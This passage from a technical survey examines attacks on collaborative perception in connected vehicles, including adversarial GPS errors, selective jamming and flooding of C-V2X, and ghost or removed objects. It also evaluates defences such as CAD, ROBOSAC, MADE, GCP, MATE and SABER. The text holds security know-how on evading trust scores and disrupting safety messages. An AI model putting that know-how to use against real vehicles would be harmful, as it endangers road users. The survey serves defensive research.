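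A deadline, which Wang and colleagues did not test, might work better. The ego vehicle could run a second detector on its own sensor data and use that output whenever the fused result is not ready within, say, 100 milliseconds. This would need spare computing power, and the attacker could still deprive the vehicle of shared data.

### False positions that misalign shared data

If a collaborator reports a position 1 m too far left, everything it contributes appears 1 m too far left on the ego vehicle's map. An insider can falsify the pose directly, and an outsider can cause the same error with counterfeit satellite signals.

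*AdvGPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculates which GPS errors would do the most harm while looking like ordinary inaccuracy. It allows errors of up to 1.118 m along each horizontal axis, 1.395 m in height and 0.141° in each angle, based on average errors from an earlier study. The attack takes ten gradient steps on a substitute model, so the attacker does not need the victim's model. The objective rewards moving the shared points, changing the statistics of the resulting feature maps and increasing detection errors.

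The table shows AP at an IoU of 0.5 on 594 frames from OPV2V. Random errors and AdvGPS changed only positions, within the same limits. A car that shared nothing had an AP of 55.7.

| Fusion model | Correct positions | Random errors | AdvGPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 91.8 | 65.7 | 50.2 |
| F-Cooper | 89.8 | 52.6 | 29.9 |
| V2VAM | 92.0 | 56.8 | 42.2 |
| V2X-ViT | 92.8 | 58.9 | 43.3 |
| CoBEVT | 90.4 | 57.0 | 39.7 |

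In the SOMBRA paper, Wang and colleagues objected that this damage was only marginally greater than that of random noise, and that the tested models assume nearly accurate positions. The first objection is overstated, because although random errors account for 62–71% of the drop, AdvGPS caused a further drop of 15 to 23 points. AdvGPS also made all five models perform worse with sharing than without it, while random errors did so only for F-Cooper.

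The second objection is stronger, because a system that corrects poses before fusion might remove much of the error. But V2X-ViT was designed to account for positioning errors and lost about as much as the others.

AdvGPS lowered detection accuracy most when it changed horizontal position. Changing a single horizontal coordinate reduced V2X-ViT's AP to 39.6, while changing only the heading reduced it to 80.1. Moving a 2 m wide box 1.118 m sideways reduces its IoU with the original to 0.28, whereas a heading error of 0.141° moves an object 50 m away by only 12 cm.

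Li and colleagues changed position values in a dataset rather than transmitting false satellite signals. To reproduce their results on a road, an outsider would have to induce precise position errors in several receivers and update those errors in every frame. Random errors do not require this control, so their effects better indicate what crude spoofing could achieve.

### Jamming and denial of service

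An attacker can also stop messages from arriving. Recent work mostly concerns cellular V2X (C-V2X), in which cars send messages directly to each other using mobile-phone technology. No base station assigns time slots, so each car listens, picks a slot that seems free and keeps it for several messages before it may choose again. Signatures protect the content of a message but not this scheduling, so an outsider can attack it without valid credentials.

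The regular timing makes selective jamming possible. *Towards Protecting 5G Sidelink Scheduling in C-V2X Against Intelligent DoS Attacks* (Twardokus and Rahbari, 2023) showed that an attacker can predict when a particular car will transmit and disrupt only the short part of the transmission that receivers need to decode the message. In tests with software-defined radios and commercial C-V2X equipment, this cut delivery of the target's messages by 90% within seconds. A second attack, which exploited the way cars choose transmission slots, reduced delivery across the whole channel to under 25%.

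Their countermeasures stopped one attack completely and reduced the effect of the other by 80%. To counter selective jamming, cars can send some messages outside their regular slots. *Interleaved One-Shot SPS Performance under Smart DoS Attacks in C-V2X Networks* (2024) found in simulations that these unscheduled messages improved delivery under attack, particularly in light traffic. In dense traffic, crude attacks become almost as effective as sophisticated ones, according to *Denial-of-Service Attacks on C-V2X Networks* (2020).

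If an attacker reserves many of the slots, honest cars have to wait for a free one. *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on C-V2X–Enabled Road Safety* (Ashik and Hossain, 2026) simulates this on a three-lane motorway and measures the age of information, which is the time since the sender generated the newest message that the receiver has. Forward collision warnings need data less than 100 milliseconds old 99.99% of the time. When the attacker took 90% of the usable slots, the data was that fresh only 84.68% of the time. About 14% of messages also missed the looser 400-millisecond limit for lane-change warnings.

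The usual measure, the share of transmitted messages that arrive, barely changed because it excludes messages that never got a slot. But Ashik and Hossain set the attacker's share of slots as an input, so their result does not show that one ordinary radio could take 90% of the slots.

Flooding attacks target the receiver. In *Real-World Evaluation of Protocol-Compliant Denial-of-Service Attacks*, Tine, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) sent valid but excessive traffic to commercial on-board units. One type of flood cut message delivery by up to 87% and raised the delay to over 400 milliseconds, when the design goal is under 50. A second type, which used oversized status messages, delayed or suppressed collision warnings, and the two together prevented the warnings entirely.

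These results help explain why flooding caused no extra collisions in the traffic simulation by Gaber and colleagues. The 374 simulated attackers sent 234,637 messages in an hour, or about 65 a second across the whole area, which is probably too few to overload a receiver.

### What remains without messages

A car whose radio link is jammed can still use its own sensors. In the SOMBRA paper, Wang and colleagues point out that jamming shortens the car's view but does not falsify its detections, and that it cannot hide one chosen object. Perception suffers most at long range and behind obstacles, where shared data helps most.

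Receiving part of a message can be worse than receiving none. *Pragmatic Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception via Generative Communication Mechanism* (2025), which introduced the GenComm system, tested this on V2X-Real by setting random parts of the shared data to zero. Sharing still improved detection when up to 40% of the data was missing. Above that level, the remaining data was closer to noise and could reduce accuracy, so a receiver may be better off discarding a badly damaged message.

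The car also needs a safe response when information it depends on disappears. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact...* (Bello, Comert and colleagues, 2026) simulated a street in South Carolina with automated cars that rely on messages from traffic lights. In 954 runs, it compared two responses to a flooding attack that blocked these messages. The attack increased red-light running by 68% when the cars kept driving on their own sensors, and by 12%, which was not statistically significant, when they made a controlled stop.

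The simulated cars could not recognise a red light by camera, so the 68% figure does not apply to cars that can. The simulation suggests that ordinary congestion can harm the channel more than an attacker does. Without an attack, the share of traffic-light messages delivered fell from 61% when 10% of cars were connected to 26% when 90% were. The flood reduced it further, to about 18%. Bello and colleagues note that these delivery rates come from a model and need checking in the field.

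### Ordinary delay, loss and position errors

Safety applications must cope with some faults even when nobody attacks. *LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six such applications in simulation. Each application has a limit on how old its data may be. If a sender transmits every T seconds and messages take L seconds to arrive, the data are at least kT + L seconds old after k losses in a row. The last column applies this formula to ten messages a second and a delay of 10 milliseconds.

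| Application | Data it uses | Maximum age | Losses in a row that exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-light violation warning | Traffic-light timing | 1.0 s | 10 |
| Speed advice for green lights | Traffic-light timing | 1.0 s | 10 |
| Crossing-traffic warning | Vehicle status | 0.5 s | 5 |
| Left-turn assistance | Vehicle status (also light timing) | 0.5 s (1.0 s) | 5 (10) |
| Forward collision warning | Vehicle status | 0.3 s | 3 |
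| Emergency braking alert | Vehicle status | 0.3 s | 3 |

If 10% of messages are lost independently, the chance of losing any given three in a row is 0.1%. At the 87% loss rate from the flooding test, it is 66%. Real losses often come in bursts, for example behind a building, so long gaps are more common than they would be if losses were independent.

To find out whether a fault caused a failure, Wu and colleagues ran each scenario with a duplicate car that had perfect information. They counted a failure only if the car that relied on messages violated a safety rule and its duplicate did not. Of 50 scenarios with faults, 7 initially met this test. The applications detected or tolerated most missing, delayed or outdated messages. They were more vulnerable to messages that looked current but were wrong, such as a traffic-light message that still showed green after the light had turned red.

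The team then let software adjust the timing, severity and traffic conditions of the other 43 scenarios, which raised the total to 32. An attacker who can choose the moment is therefore more dangerous than the first result implies. Neither figure is an estimate of how often faults cause accidents, because the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and made some deliberately weak. The applications also followed simplified rules, and most of the search ran in a reduced simulator.

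Collaborative perception tolerates much less delay and position error than forward collision warning, which accepts data up to 0.3 seconds old and position errors of up to 1.5 m. In *V2V4Real*, a delay of 0.1 seconds clearly reduced detection accuracy. In the AdvGPS tests, random position errors of at most 1.118 m along each horizontal axis removed most of the benefit of sharing.

An age limit on messages cannot help if the receiver cannot detect that a message is missing. A car can detect silence from a nearby traffic light that should be transmitting, but it may have no information that a hidden car exists. Wu and colleagues simulated three cars in a row, in which the first braked hard, out of the third car's view and radio range. When the middle car relayed the warning, the third braked 1.49 seconds after the first and never crashed in ten runs. Without the relay, the third car braked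 only once the danger was visible, 3.52 seconds after the first, and crashed in seven of ten runs.

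## Detecting false data by comparing views

An insider's false data carries a valid signature and can look physically plausible, but it may still contradict what honest vehicles measure. If an attacker reports a car on an empty stretch of road, an honest vehicle that can see that stretch has lidar points from bare ground there. The CAD defence compares ground plans that vehicles exchange for this purpose. Most other defences, including ROBOSAC, MADE, the CP-Guard family and GCP, compare what the ego vehicle detects with and without its collaborators' data.

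### How CAD compares occupancy maps

Zhang and colleagues published CAD (Collaborative Anomaly Detection) together with their ray-casting and feature-map attacks. Each vehicle sends an occupancy map along with its normal data. This is a ground plan marking which areas the vehicle sees as free, occupied or unknown. The defence works as follows:

1. **Build the map.** The vehicle discards laser points that lie off the road or on the ground and groups the rest into objects. The outline of each group is an occupied area. The software then divides the surroundings into 360 sectors of 1° each and marks stretches with only ground points as free. Everything else is unknown, including anything more than 50 m away, where the points are sparse.
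2. **Synchronise the maps.** Each object on a map comes with an estimate of its motion, so the receiver can move it to where it should be at the time of the receiver's latest scan. A car at 10 m/s travels 0.5 m in 50 milliseconds. Without this step, a strip of 0.5 × 2 = 1 m² could be occupied on one map and free on another.
3. **Find contradictions.** The receiver looks for areas that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied.
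4. **Merge the maps and check the detections.** The receiver combines the maps and compares the result with the boxes from collaborative perception.

Let Oᵢ and Fᵢ be the occupied and free areas on vehicle i's map, with i = 0 for the ego vehicle. The disputed area D is the union, over all pairs of vehicles, of

Oᵢ ∩ Fⱼ

The merged map then consists of

O′ = O₀ ∪ (⋃Oᵢ − D − F₀)

F′ = F₀ ∪ (⋃Fᵢ − D − O₀)

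The ego vehicle's own map therefore always takes priority, and disputed areas outside its view are marked unknown. For each detected box b, CAD calculates b ∩ F′, the part of the box that lies on free ground. If this part is large, the box may be a ghost. For each occupied area o in O′, CAD calculates the part that no detected box covers. If this part is large, an object may have been removed. Thresholds on the size of these parts filter out small errors.

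Suppose a ghost car of 4 m by 2 m appears behind a truck, in an area that only an honest collaborator and the attacker can see. If the attacker's map leaves that area unknown, the merged map shows it as free and the whole 8 m² of the ghost triggers an alert. If the attacker marks it as occupied, the two maps conflict and the area becomes unknown. CAD still reports the conflict, but it cannot determine which vehicle sent the false map.

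### What CAD detected

Zhang and colleagues tested CAD on their simulated cases, with the attacker also falsifying its own occupancy map. The table's third column gives the share of all attack cases in which CAD flagged the target area. The last two columns cover the whole scene, including mistakes the detector would have made without an attack.

| Attack | Attack succeeded | Target area flagged | All detection errors flagged | False-alarm rate |
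|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, spoofing | 86.0% | 83.8% | 80.9% | 2.0% |
| Early fusion, removal | 87.3% | 81.2% | 38.0% | 5.6% |
| Intermediate fusion, spoofing | 90.0% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 2.0% |
| Intermediate fusion, removal | 99.3% | 83.6% | 42.5% | 2.2% |
| Late fusion, spoofing | 98.7% | 80.8% | 84.8% | 2.7% |

The low removal figures in the fourth column come mostly from ordinary misses beyond the maps' range. CAD also flagged every frame of the older untargeted attack.

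The 2023 preprint by Zhang and colleagues gives a detection rate of 91.5% in its abstract, and the 2024 conference version repeats it, although its table shows 81% to 84%. Neither version explains the difference, but the 91.5% probably covers only successful attacks, while the table covers all cases. Across the four attacks on early and intermediate fusion, CAD flagged an average of 83.0% of all cases, and the attacks succeeded in 90.65%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 91.6%, close to the rate in the abstract. Even on that basis, the rate for removal in intermediate fusion is only about 84%. The claim of a false-alarm rate under 3% does not hold for removal in early fusion, where the rate was 5.6%.

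CAD was less reliable for small road users. When pedestrians were the targets, it flagged 78.4% of errors in the spoofing tests and 38.2% in the removal tests, but the false-alarm rates rose to 14.5% and 13.9%. For cyclists, it flagged 81.7% and 29.4%, with false-alarm rates of 6.5% and 6.2%. (These figures correct the paper, which swaps the labels for detection and false-alarm rates, as its own comparison with cars shows.) Detecting small objects requires a low threshold, so minor map errors can trigger false alarms. If the outline of a 4 m long car is 10 cm too far to one side, the error covers 0.4 m², more than a standing pedestrian does.

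Timing errors also affect detection. With scans randomly delayed by 100 milliseconds and false alarms kept under 5%, CAD flagged about 60% of errors in the spoofing tests and 40% in the removal tests. Without synchronisation, it flagged only 35% and 15%.

The whole process took 92 milliseconds on a computer installed in a car, just within the 100 milliseconds between scans. It runs alongside detection without delaying it. Each map is about 10 KB, so sending ten a second takes roughly 0.8 megabits per second, about 5% of the bandwidth that intermediate fusion used in *V2V4Real*.

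On the Mcity recordings, CAD had a detection rate of 85.3% and a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. In the right-turn scenario, the ghost was in the victim's blind spot, but another honest car could see the area and exposed the ghost. Warnings came an average of 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. Like the attacks, CAD was tested on replayed recordings, which cannot show whether a car could have used that time to avoid the danger.

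All these results depend on at least one honest vehicle seeing the attacked area. In the simulated scenes, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 m of the victim and 99.9% within 10 m. Coverage would be lower on a road with fewer connected vehicles.

### Random groups of collaborators

CAD requires vehicles to build and send an extra map. In *Among Us*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) proposed ROBOSAC, a defence that uses only the feature maps vehicles already share. The ego vehicle first detects objects from its own data. It then detects them again after fusing its data with those of a random group of collaborators, and compares the two sets of bounding boxes. If they differ by no more than a set threshold, it accepts the fused result. Otherwise it tries another random group. If no group passes within a set number of attempts, it uses only its own detections.

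The number of draws needed depends on q, the chance that a random group contains no attacker. After N draws, the chance of having drawn at least one such group is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

Suppose one of five collaborators is dishonest and the ego vehicle wants two partners. Six of the ten possible pairs contain only honest vehicles, so q = 0.6. The chance of finding a clean pair within five draws is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 98.98%, so reaching 99% takes a sixth draw. With two dishonest collaborators, only three of the ten pairs are clean, so q = 0.3 and reaching 99% takes 13 draws.

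Li and colleagues calculate a lower number of draws because they treat the members of a group as independent. If a fraction η of collaborators is dishonest, they set q = (1 − η)ˢ for a group of s. For a pair with η = 0.2, this gives 0.64 instead of 0.6. The error grows with the size of the group, as the table shows for five collaborators. The last column gives the share of frames in which ROBOSAC reached agreement within the number of draws their formula gives for 99% confidence.

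| Dishonest | Group size | True q | Draws, their formula | Draws, exact | Agreement within their number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 97% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 9 | 21 | 89% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 11 | 13 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 19 | 44 | 86% |

The exact count predicts 87% for both of the larger groups, close to the measured 89% and 86%. Drawing the same group twice also wastes time. Without repeats, the ego vehicle would find a clean pair by the fifth draw with one dishonest collaborator and by the eighth with two. With only five collaborators, it could also check each one separately. Random groups save time mainly when there are many more vehicles than the ego vehicle needs.

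Li and colleagues tested detection on a single 100-frame scene from V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset, with five collaborators and one attacker. AP at an IoU of 0.5 was 39.7 without a defence and 63.5 for the ego vehicle alone. ROBOSAC reached 77.3 when it could draw up to seven groups of three, close to the 78.0 reached with three honest collaborators.

Each draw took 27 milliseconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card, after 17 milliseconds for the ego vehicle's own detection. About seven draws fit into the 200 milliseconds between frames in this dataset, but only three fit into the 100 milliseconds between frames from a typical scanner. With three draws, ROBOSAC found a clean group in 77% of frames, and AP was 74.8.

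ROBOSAC also requires the share of dishonest collaborators as an input. Li and colleagues estimate it by starting with the full group and trying smaller ones until the results agree. This took about 8 draws in total with one attacker and 38 with three, spread over several frames. The method assumes that the share stays constant, which is unlikely when cars continually join and leave the group.

One advantage of comparing results is that the defence does not need examples of attacks. A detector trained to withstand PGD had an AP of 75.6 against it but only 43.2 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient-based method. ROBOSAC, which compares results, scored 77.9 and 74.5 respectively. However, both attacks create many errors, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who makes only subtle changes to the output might pass the check.

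### Checking each collaborator separately

*MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) checks collaborators one at a time. For each one, the ego vehicle compares its own detections with the result of fusing only that collaborator's data, and calculates two numbers.

The first is the match loss. The software pairs each box from the ego vehicle's own list with a box from the fused list and gives the pair a loss of

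max(p − p′, 0) + (1 − IoU)

where p is the box's confidence without the collaborator and p′ its confidence with it. If the fused list has no matching box, p′ and the IoU are both zero. The match loss is the average over the ego vehicle's boxes. For example, if the ego vehicle detects ten cars and fusion removes one that had a confidence of 0.9, that car contributes 1.9. If nothing else changes, the match loss is 0.19.

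The average covers only boxes on the ego vehicle's own list, so a ghost does not affect it if the other boxes stay the same. The second number may help. The software takes the fused feature map and subtracts the one the ego vehicle would have without the collaborator. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and reconstructs it, then processes the difference. It was trained only on honest data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unusual change.

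Zhao and colleagues compare both numbers with values from honest vehicles. If 27 of 2,800 honest examples have a match loss at least as high as the collaborator's, the p-value is (27 + 1) / (2,800 + 1), or about 0.01. MADE flags the collaborator if one p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. This rule, called the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, is meant to limit false accusations across several tests.

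On V2X-Sim scenes with four vehicles and one attacker, a defender who always removed the attacker would have had an AP of 59.8 at an IoU of 0.5.

| Largest change to a feature value | Attackers flagged | Honest vehicles flagged | AP without defence | AP with MADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59.3% | 7.6% | 53.3 | 56.9 |
| 0.1 | 95.8% | 6.9% | 36.4 | 58.5 |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 5.5% | 22.4 | 58.4 |

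MADE misses many weak attacks, though these also do less damage to overall accuracy. The attacks in this test are designed to cause errors everywhere, so the test does not measure how well MADE would detect a single well-placed ghost. A false-alarm rate of 7% is also high for a check that runs ten times a second, because the check would flag each honest collaborator about every 1.5 seconds.

Attackers who coordinate can each make a smaller change. When all three collaborators attacked together, the ego vehicle's AP was 44.0 with MADE, lower than the 49.6 it achieved by ignoring all three.

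Zhao and colleagues also tested MADE on DAIR-V2X, a dataset recorded on real roads with one vehicle and one roadside unit. The roadside unit was the attacker, so the best possible defence was to stop sharing. Under a medium-strength attack, MADE reached an AP of 59.2, just below the 59.4 that the vehicle reached alone, so this test does not show that MADE can protect useful collaboration.

Without an attack, sharing raised AP from 59.4 to 65.0, but with MADE it was only 60.6. The defence therefore removed about four-fifths of the benefit of sharing, presumably because it often rejected the honest roadside unit. With the match loss alone, AP was 64.9, so the autoencoder probably caused this drop.

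### The CP-Guard family

CP-Guard, presented in 2025, also checks whether the ego vehicle's view agrees with the fused result. A related defence, CP-Guard+, trains a classifier to recognise manipulated feature maps directly. This avoids repeated fusion but requires examples of attacks. *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extends the original CP-Guard.

CP-uniGuard splits collaborators into two random groups and fuses each with the ego vehicle's data. It accepts a group that agrees with the ego vehicle's own detections and keeps splitting any group that disagrees until it has isolated the attackers. Unlike ROBOSAC, it does not need to know how many attackers there are.

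With five collaborators, the ego vehicle first checks a group of two and a group of three. If the only attacker is in the group of two, identifying it takes two more checks. If it is in the group of three, it takes two or four more. The average is 4.8 checks, which matches the 4.79 that Hu and colleagues measured. With two attackers, the measured average rose to 6.60, and with four it was 8.00. Checking the five collaborators individually takes five checks, so splitting saves almost nothing in a group this small, even with one attacker. With 32 collaborators and one attacker, splitting would take ten checks instead of 32.

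The agreement score is based on MADE's match loss, rescaled so that 1 means perfect agreement, so it also ignores additional boxes. Hu and colleagues continuously adjust the threshold, placing it halfway between a high percentile of recent scores from accepted groups and a low percentile of scores from rejected ones. Their published proof that this limits false accusations to a chosen rate contains an error. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9 for honest groups and between 0.1 and 0.5 for groups with an attacker. For a target rate of 5%, the threshold would be (0.875 + 0.12) / 2, or about 0.5, and the defence would reject nearly 20% of honest groups.

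On V2X-Sim, CP-uniGuard reached an AP of 80.4 against PGD and 80.2 against the Carlini–Wagner attack. CP-Guard+ scored 71.7 and 73.9 when it had not been trained on the attack being tested. ROBOSAC's listed scores of 77.9 and 74.5 match those in its original paper, where it used only three of the four honest collaborators. Part of CP-uniGuard's lead over ROBOSAC may therefore come from fusing more data.

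On DAIR-V2X, CP-uniGuard scored 58.3, and Hu and colleagues describe 59.4 as the upper bound without an attack. Zhao and colleagues also report 59.4 for a vehicle that removes the roadside unit. If the two figures are the same measurement, CP-uniGuard did slightly worse than a car that shares nothing.

The defence is also slow. Identifying the attacker in a group of five took 1.71 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 24 m. It would have to rely on earlier decisions for about 17 frames while it completed a new check.

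### Checking movement over time

A ghost car may look plausible in a single frame but move in a way no real car could. *GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a comparison of views with a check on movement.

GCP weights each difference between views by how confident the ego vehicle is about that location, so a contradiction on the open road ahead counts much more than one behind a truck. Tao and colleagues argue that without this weighting, earlier checks can mistake a useful detection in a blind spot for an attack.

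The movement check covers boxes that the ego vehicle is unsure about or cannot detect, which this weighting largely ignores. It follows each box back through the previous five frames by looking for the best match in each. A neural network trained on normal traffic then tries to reconstruct the sequence of positions. A poor reconstruction or a missing match in an earlier frame raises the collaborator's anomaly score. GCP adds the spatial and movement scores and applies the same kind of statistical test as MADE.

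The team compared the defences on V2X-Sim with two attackers, who sent false data only some of the time. The table shows AP at an IoU of 0.5. The ego vehicle scored 64.1 alone and 80.5 when sharing data without attackers. "Voting on boxes" is a simple late-fusion method that filters objects by agreement between vehicles.

| Defence | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 17.7 |
| Voting on boxes | 71.2 | 70.5 |
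| ROBOSAC | 73.3 | 73.9 |
| CP-Guard | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| MADE | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| GCP | 77.5 | 76.8 |

GCP's lead over MADE is only about half a point here, and the movement check contributed little, since GCP still reached 77.2 against PGD without it. The check made a larger difference against an attack that Tao and colleagues designed to hide errors in the victim's blind spots, raising AP from 69.2 to 76.6. The other defences in the table did worse against that attack.

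GCP took 26 milliseconds per frame, so it could run on every scan. Without attackers, it lowered AP from 80.5 to 78.4, losing about an eighth of the benefit of sharing. But Tao and colleagues set the statistical test to tolerate a false discovery rate of 36%, meaning up to about a third of its positive results could be wrong. They chose this value using 389 samples from a single scene.

The movement check can also penalise an honest collaborator when its report matters most. When a car first emerges from behind a building, the check has no earlier positions to match it with, so the collaborator that reports it receives a higher anomaly score. Tao and colleagues do not report how often this happens. They acknowledge that a ghost on a smooth, realistic path might pass the check.

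### Can the ego vehicle judge what it cannot detect?

ROBOSAC, MADE and CP-uniGuard all treat the ego vehicle's own view as the reference, which works well for nearby objects. Zhang and colleagues calculated how CAD would perform if an attacker disputed so much of the other maps that only the ego vehicle's remained. CAD would still flag 70% to 78% of errors in the spoofing tests, compared with 80% to 85% using all maps. In the removal tests, it would flag 24% to 29%, compared with 38% to 43% using all maps. Most of CAD's success against spoofing in these tests therefore came from the victim's own sensors, but the targets were all within 30 m of the victim.

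The *V2V4Real* results showed that a car detects little on its own beyond 50 m, so most of what a collaborator correctly reports at that range is missing from the ego vehicle's own detections. Counting every additional box as a disagreement therefore penalises the most useful collaborators, but ignoring additional boxes, as the match loss does, lets ghosts through. GCP's weighting reduces false accusations, but determining whether an object in a blind spot is real still depends on the movement check.

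Views from other vehicles can help, but only if the ego vehicle can tell which ones to trust. An earlier framework, MDS, compares detections with the ego vehicle's own map and then takes a majority vote among several vehicles. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can send false data only to the victim, so the other vehicles never receive it and cannot dispute it. CAD avoids this problem by sending the other vehicles' maps to the victim, where its detection rate was 9 to 15 percentage points higher than that of MDS. But when vehicles disagree about an area the victim cannot see, CAD cannot determine which is right, so some defences also consider how reliable each sender has been in the past.

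The ego vehicle's own view, which serves as the reference, can also be wrong. Hu and colleagues warn that if something blocks the ego vehicle's sensors, CP-uniGuard may flag honest collaborators because their data contradicts the damaged view. An attacker could cause such a contradiction with a physical object. An error in the ego vehicle's estimated position would have a similar effect, because every collaborator's data would appear in the wrong place. If all collaborators seem wrong at once, the ego vehicle should check its own sensors and position before it rejects them.

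## Scoring how far each vehicle can be trusted

Several defences give each collaborator a trust score to settle disputes between vehicles. The score determines how much the collaborator's data count in the fused result, or whether the ego vehicle uses them at all.

### Bayesian trust in MATE

Bayesian estimation starts from a prior, an assumption made before any evidence arrives, and revises it with each observation. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, apply it to a city where cars and roadside sensors send the objects they track to a central computer. Their Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE) describes trust in each participant with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. Evidence that a participant is reliable increases α, and evidence that it is not increases β. The mean trust is

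α / (α + β)

In every frame, the central computer does the following:

1. It moves α and β part of the way back towards the prior, because an attacker can take over a car at any time and old evidence should fade.
2. It works out which objects each participant should detect. An estimate of how far each LiDAR scanner can see in every direction avoids penalising a car for missing an object behind a truck.
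3. It scores each object. Participants that report the object add evidence that it is real, and those that should detect it but don't report it add evidence against it. A participant's own trust determines how much its evidence counts.
4. It scores each participant. Reporting a trusted object raises a participant's trust, and omitting one lowers it.

Each observation has a value v, from 0 for a conflict to 1 for full agreement, and a confidence c. The update is

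α ← α + c·v

β ← β + c·(1 − v)

Participants with low trust then have less influence on an object's estimated position, and the software flags objects with low trust.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE at three simulated junctions, each with four participants. When one participant reported stationary ghost objects, MATE removed 94% of the resulting error, as measured by a score that combines misplaced, missing and false objects. When two of the four reported moving ghost objects, it removed 76%. In the third test, one participant hid two objects. The fused picture barely changed because the others still reported them, but the attacker's trust score fell quickly. The paper's figure of nearly 90% accuracy in detecting attackers measures how close the trust scores came to their ideal values of 0 and 1, not the share of attackers identified.

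### How true reports hide a lie

The three junctions had only seven or eight other road users each, so false reports made up a large share of what the attackers sent. An attacker on a busy road can send one false report among many true ones.

Suppose a vehicle starts with α = β = 1, a uniform prior that treats every level of trust as equally likely. It then makes 20 reports, each with full weight, of which 19 agree with the expected objects and one conflicts. Its mean trust is (1 + 19) / (2 + 20) = 20/22, or about 0.91. If all 20 reports had agreed, it would be 21/22, or about 0.95. The conflicting report therefore lowers the vehicle's mean trust by less than 0.05, even if it places a ghost car directly ahead of the victim.

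Watching the vehicle for longer doesn't help. If it repeats the same 19 true reports and one lie in each of ten frames, its mean trust rises to 191/202, or about 0.95, from repetition alone.

MATE can give conflicts more weight than agreement. If a conflict counts ten times as much, the mean after the first 20 reports is 20 / (20 + 11), or about 0.65. But an honest vehicle that makes one ordinary mistake in 20 reports gets the same score. When Liu and colleagues quadrupled MATE's penalty in late fusion, the share of attackers flagged for adding one ghost rose from 11% to 36%, but the share of honest vehicles flagged also rose, from 10% to 32%.

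### A separate score for each object

SABER, the defence Liu and colleagues propose, keeps MATE's overall score and adds a separate score for each selected vehicle-object pair.

SABER selects pairs for a closer check by keeping a running total that rises with each suspicious report and falls with each normal one, but never below zero. Suppose an honest vehicle misses a visible object in 5% of frames, and SABER looks for vehicles that omit one in 50%. Each omission adds ln(0.50 / 0.05), or about 2.3, and each correct report subtracts ln(0.95 / 0.50), or about 0.64. With a threshold of 6, three omissions in a row trigger a closer check, and four correct reports cancel one omission. SABER applies this only to objects near at least one vehicle, because honest errors are more common at long range.

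For a selected pair, SABER estimates from the other vehicles' reports the probability q that the object exists. It leaves out the vehicle under assessment, which could otherwise support its own ghost. Each agreement or contradiction then has the weight

λ · |2q − 1|

where λ is a fixed multiplier. If the other vehicles provide no clear evidence, q is 0.5 and the report has no effect. SABER also counts recent contradictions from before the pair was selected, so the score can fall immediately.

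The vehicle's final trust is the lower of its overall score and its worst pair score. Suppose the vehicle with a trust of 0.91 starts a pair with α = 1.82 and β = 0.18. Ten contradictions, each with a weight of 2, raise β to 20.18, and the pair's score falls to 1.82 / 22, or about 0.08. The 19 true reports about other objects cannot raise that pair's score.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on their OPV2V cases, with ten normal frames followed by ten attack frames. The table shows the share of vehicles flagged at the end when the attacker targeted one object.

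| Attack | Attackers flagged, MATE | Honest flagged, MATE | Attackers flagged, SABER | Honest flagged, SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, spoofing | 11.4% | 10.1% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Late fusion, removal | 97.2% | 14.5% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Targeted feature-map attack, spoofing | 34.3% | 20.7% | 87.6% | 1.4% |
| Targeted feature-map attack, removal | 94.7% | 26.0% | 85.9% | 1.3% |
| SOMBRA, removal | 97.1% | 26.7% | 85.9% | 1.6% |

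Some of MATE's false alarms come from the chosen threshold. A fairer comparison is the probability that a random honest vehicle has a higher trust score than a random attacker. For late-fusion removal, MATE reaches 0.94 and SABER 0.98, a modest difference. For spoofing, MATE reaches 0.53, little better than guessing, and SABER 0.96. A new ghost has no history, and in MATE the attacker's own reports make the ghost more credible.

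Leaving a vehicle's own reports out of the reference may matter more than keeping separate pair scores. With SABER's threshold unchanged, merging the pair scores into one per vehicle reduced detection of late-fusion spoofing from 100% to 75%, while including the vehicle's own reports in the reference reduced it to zero. Changing the threshold recovered much of the lost detection in both cases but produced more false alarms than the full method.

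### The cost in honest vehicles

SABER flags fewer honest vehicles than MATE, but still enough to matter. At the 5.6% rate for late-fusion spoofing, an ego vehicle with two honest collaborators would flag at least one of them about 11% of the time, if the errors are independent. The rate for each vehicle rose from 0.6% before the attack to 7.5% after 20 frames of attack. The attack itself may cause part of this increase, because the attacker's reports count towards the reference for judging honest vehicles.

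These tests lasted at most three seconds, and SABER started each one without any history, so they don't show how often SABER would exclude an honest vehicle during a normal drive. Liu and colleagues count flags but don't measure how much detection accuracy the ego vehicle loses by ignoring the flagged vehicles.

The test cases favour the defence in other ways. At least two honest vehicles could see every location where the attacker placed a ghost, and there was only one attacker. In the removal tests, the attacker always reported that the hidden object's location was within its view. If it had reported that the area was out of view, its omission would not have counted against it. Liu and colleagues exclude this behaviour from their threat model because it withholds information without contradicting anyone.

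SABER also often misses short attacks. In late fusion, it flagged 1.2% of attackers when the ghost lasted five frames, 26.6% when it lasted seven and 100% when it lasted ten. Five frames take half a second, which may be long enough to trigger braking. An attacker who switches between targets also spreads the evidence over several pairs, and SABER does not combine evidence across pairs.

### Lowering attention weights with LUCIA

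LUCIA, which Wang and colleagues presented with SOMBRA, needs no history. It compares the feature maps from a single frame and reduces the attention weight of any vehicle whose map differs from the others:

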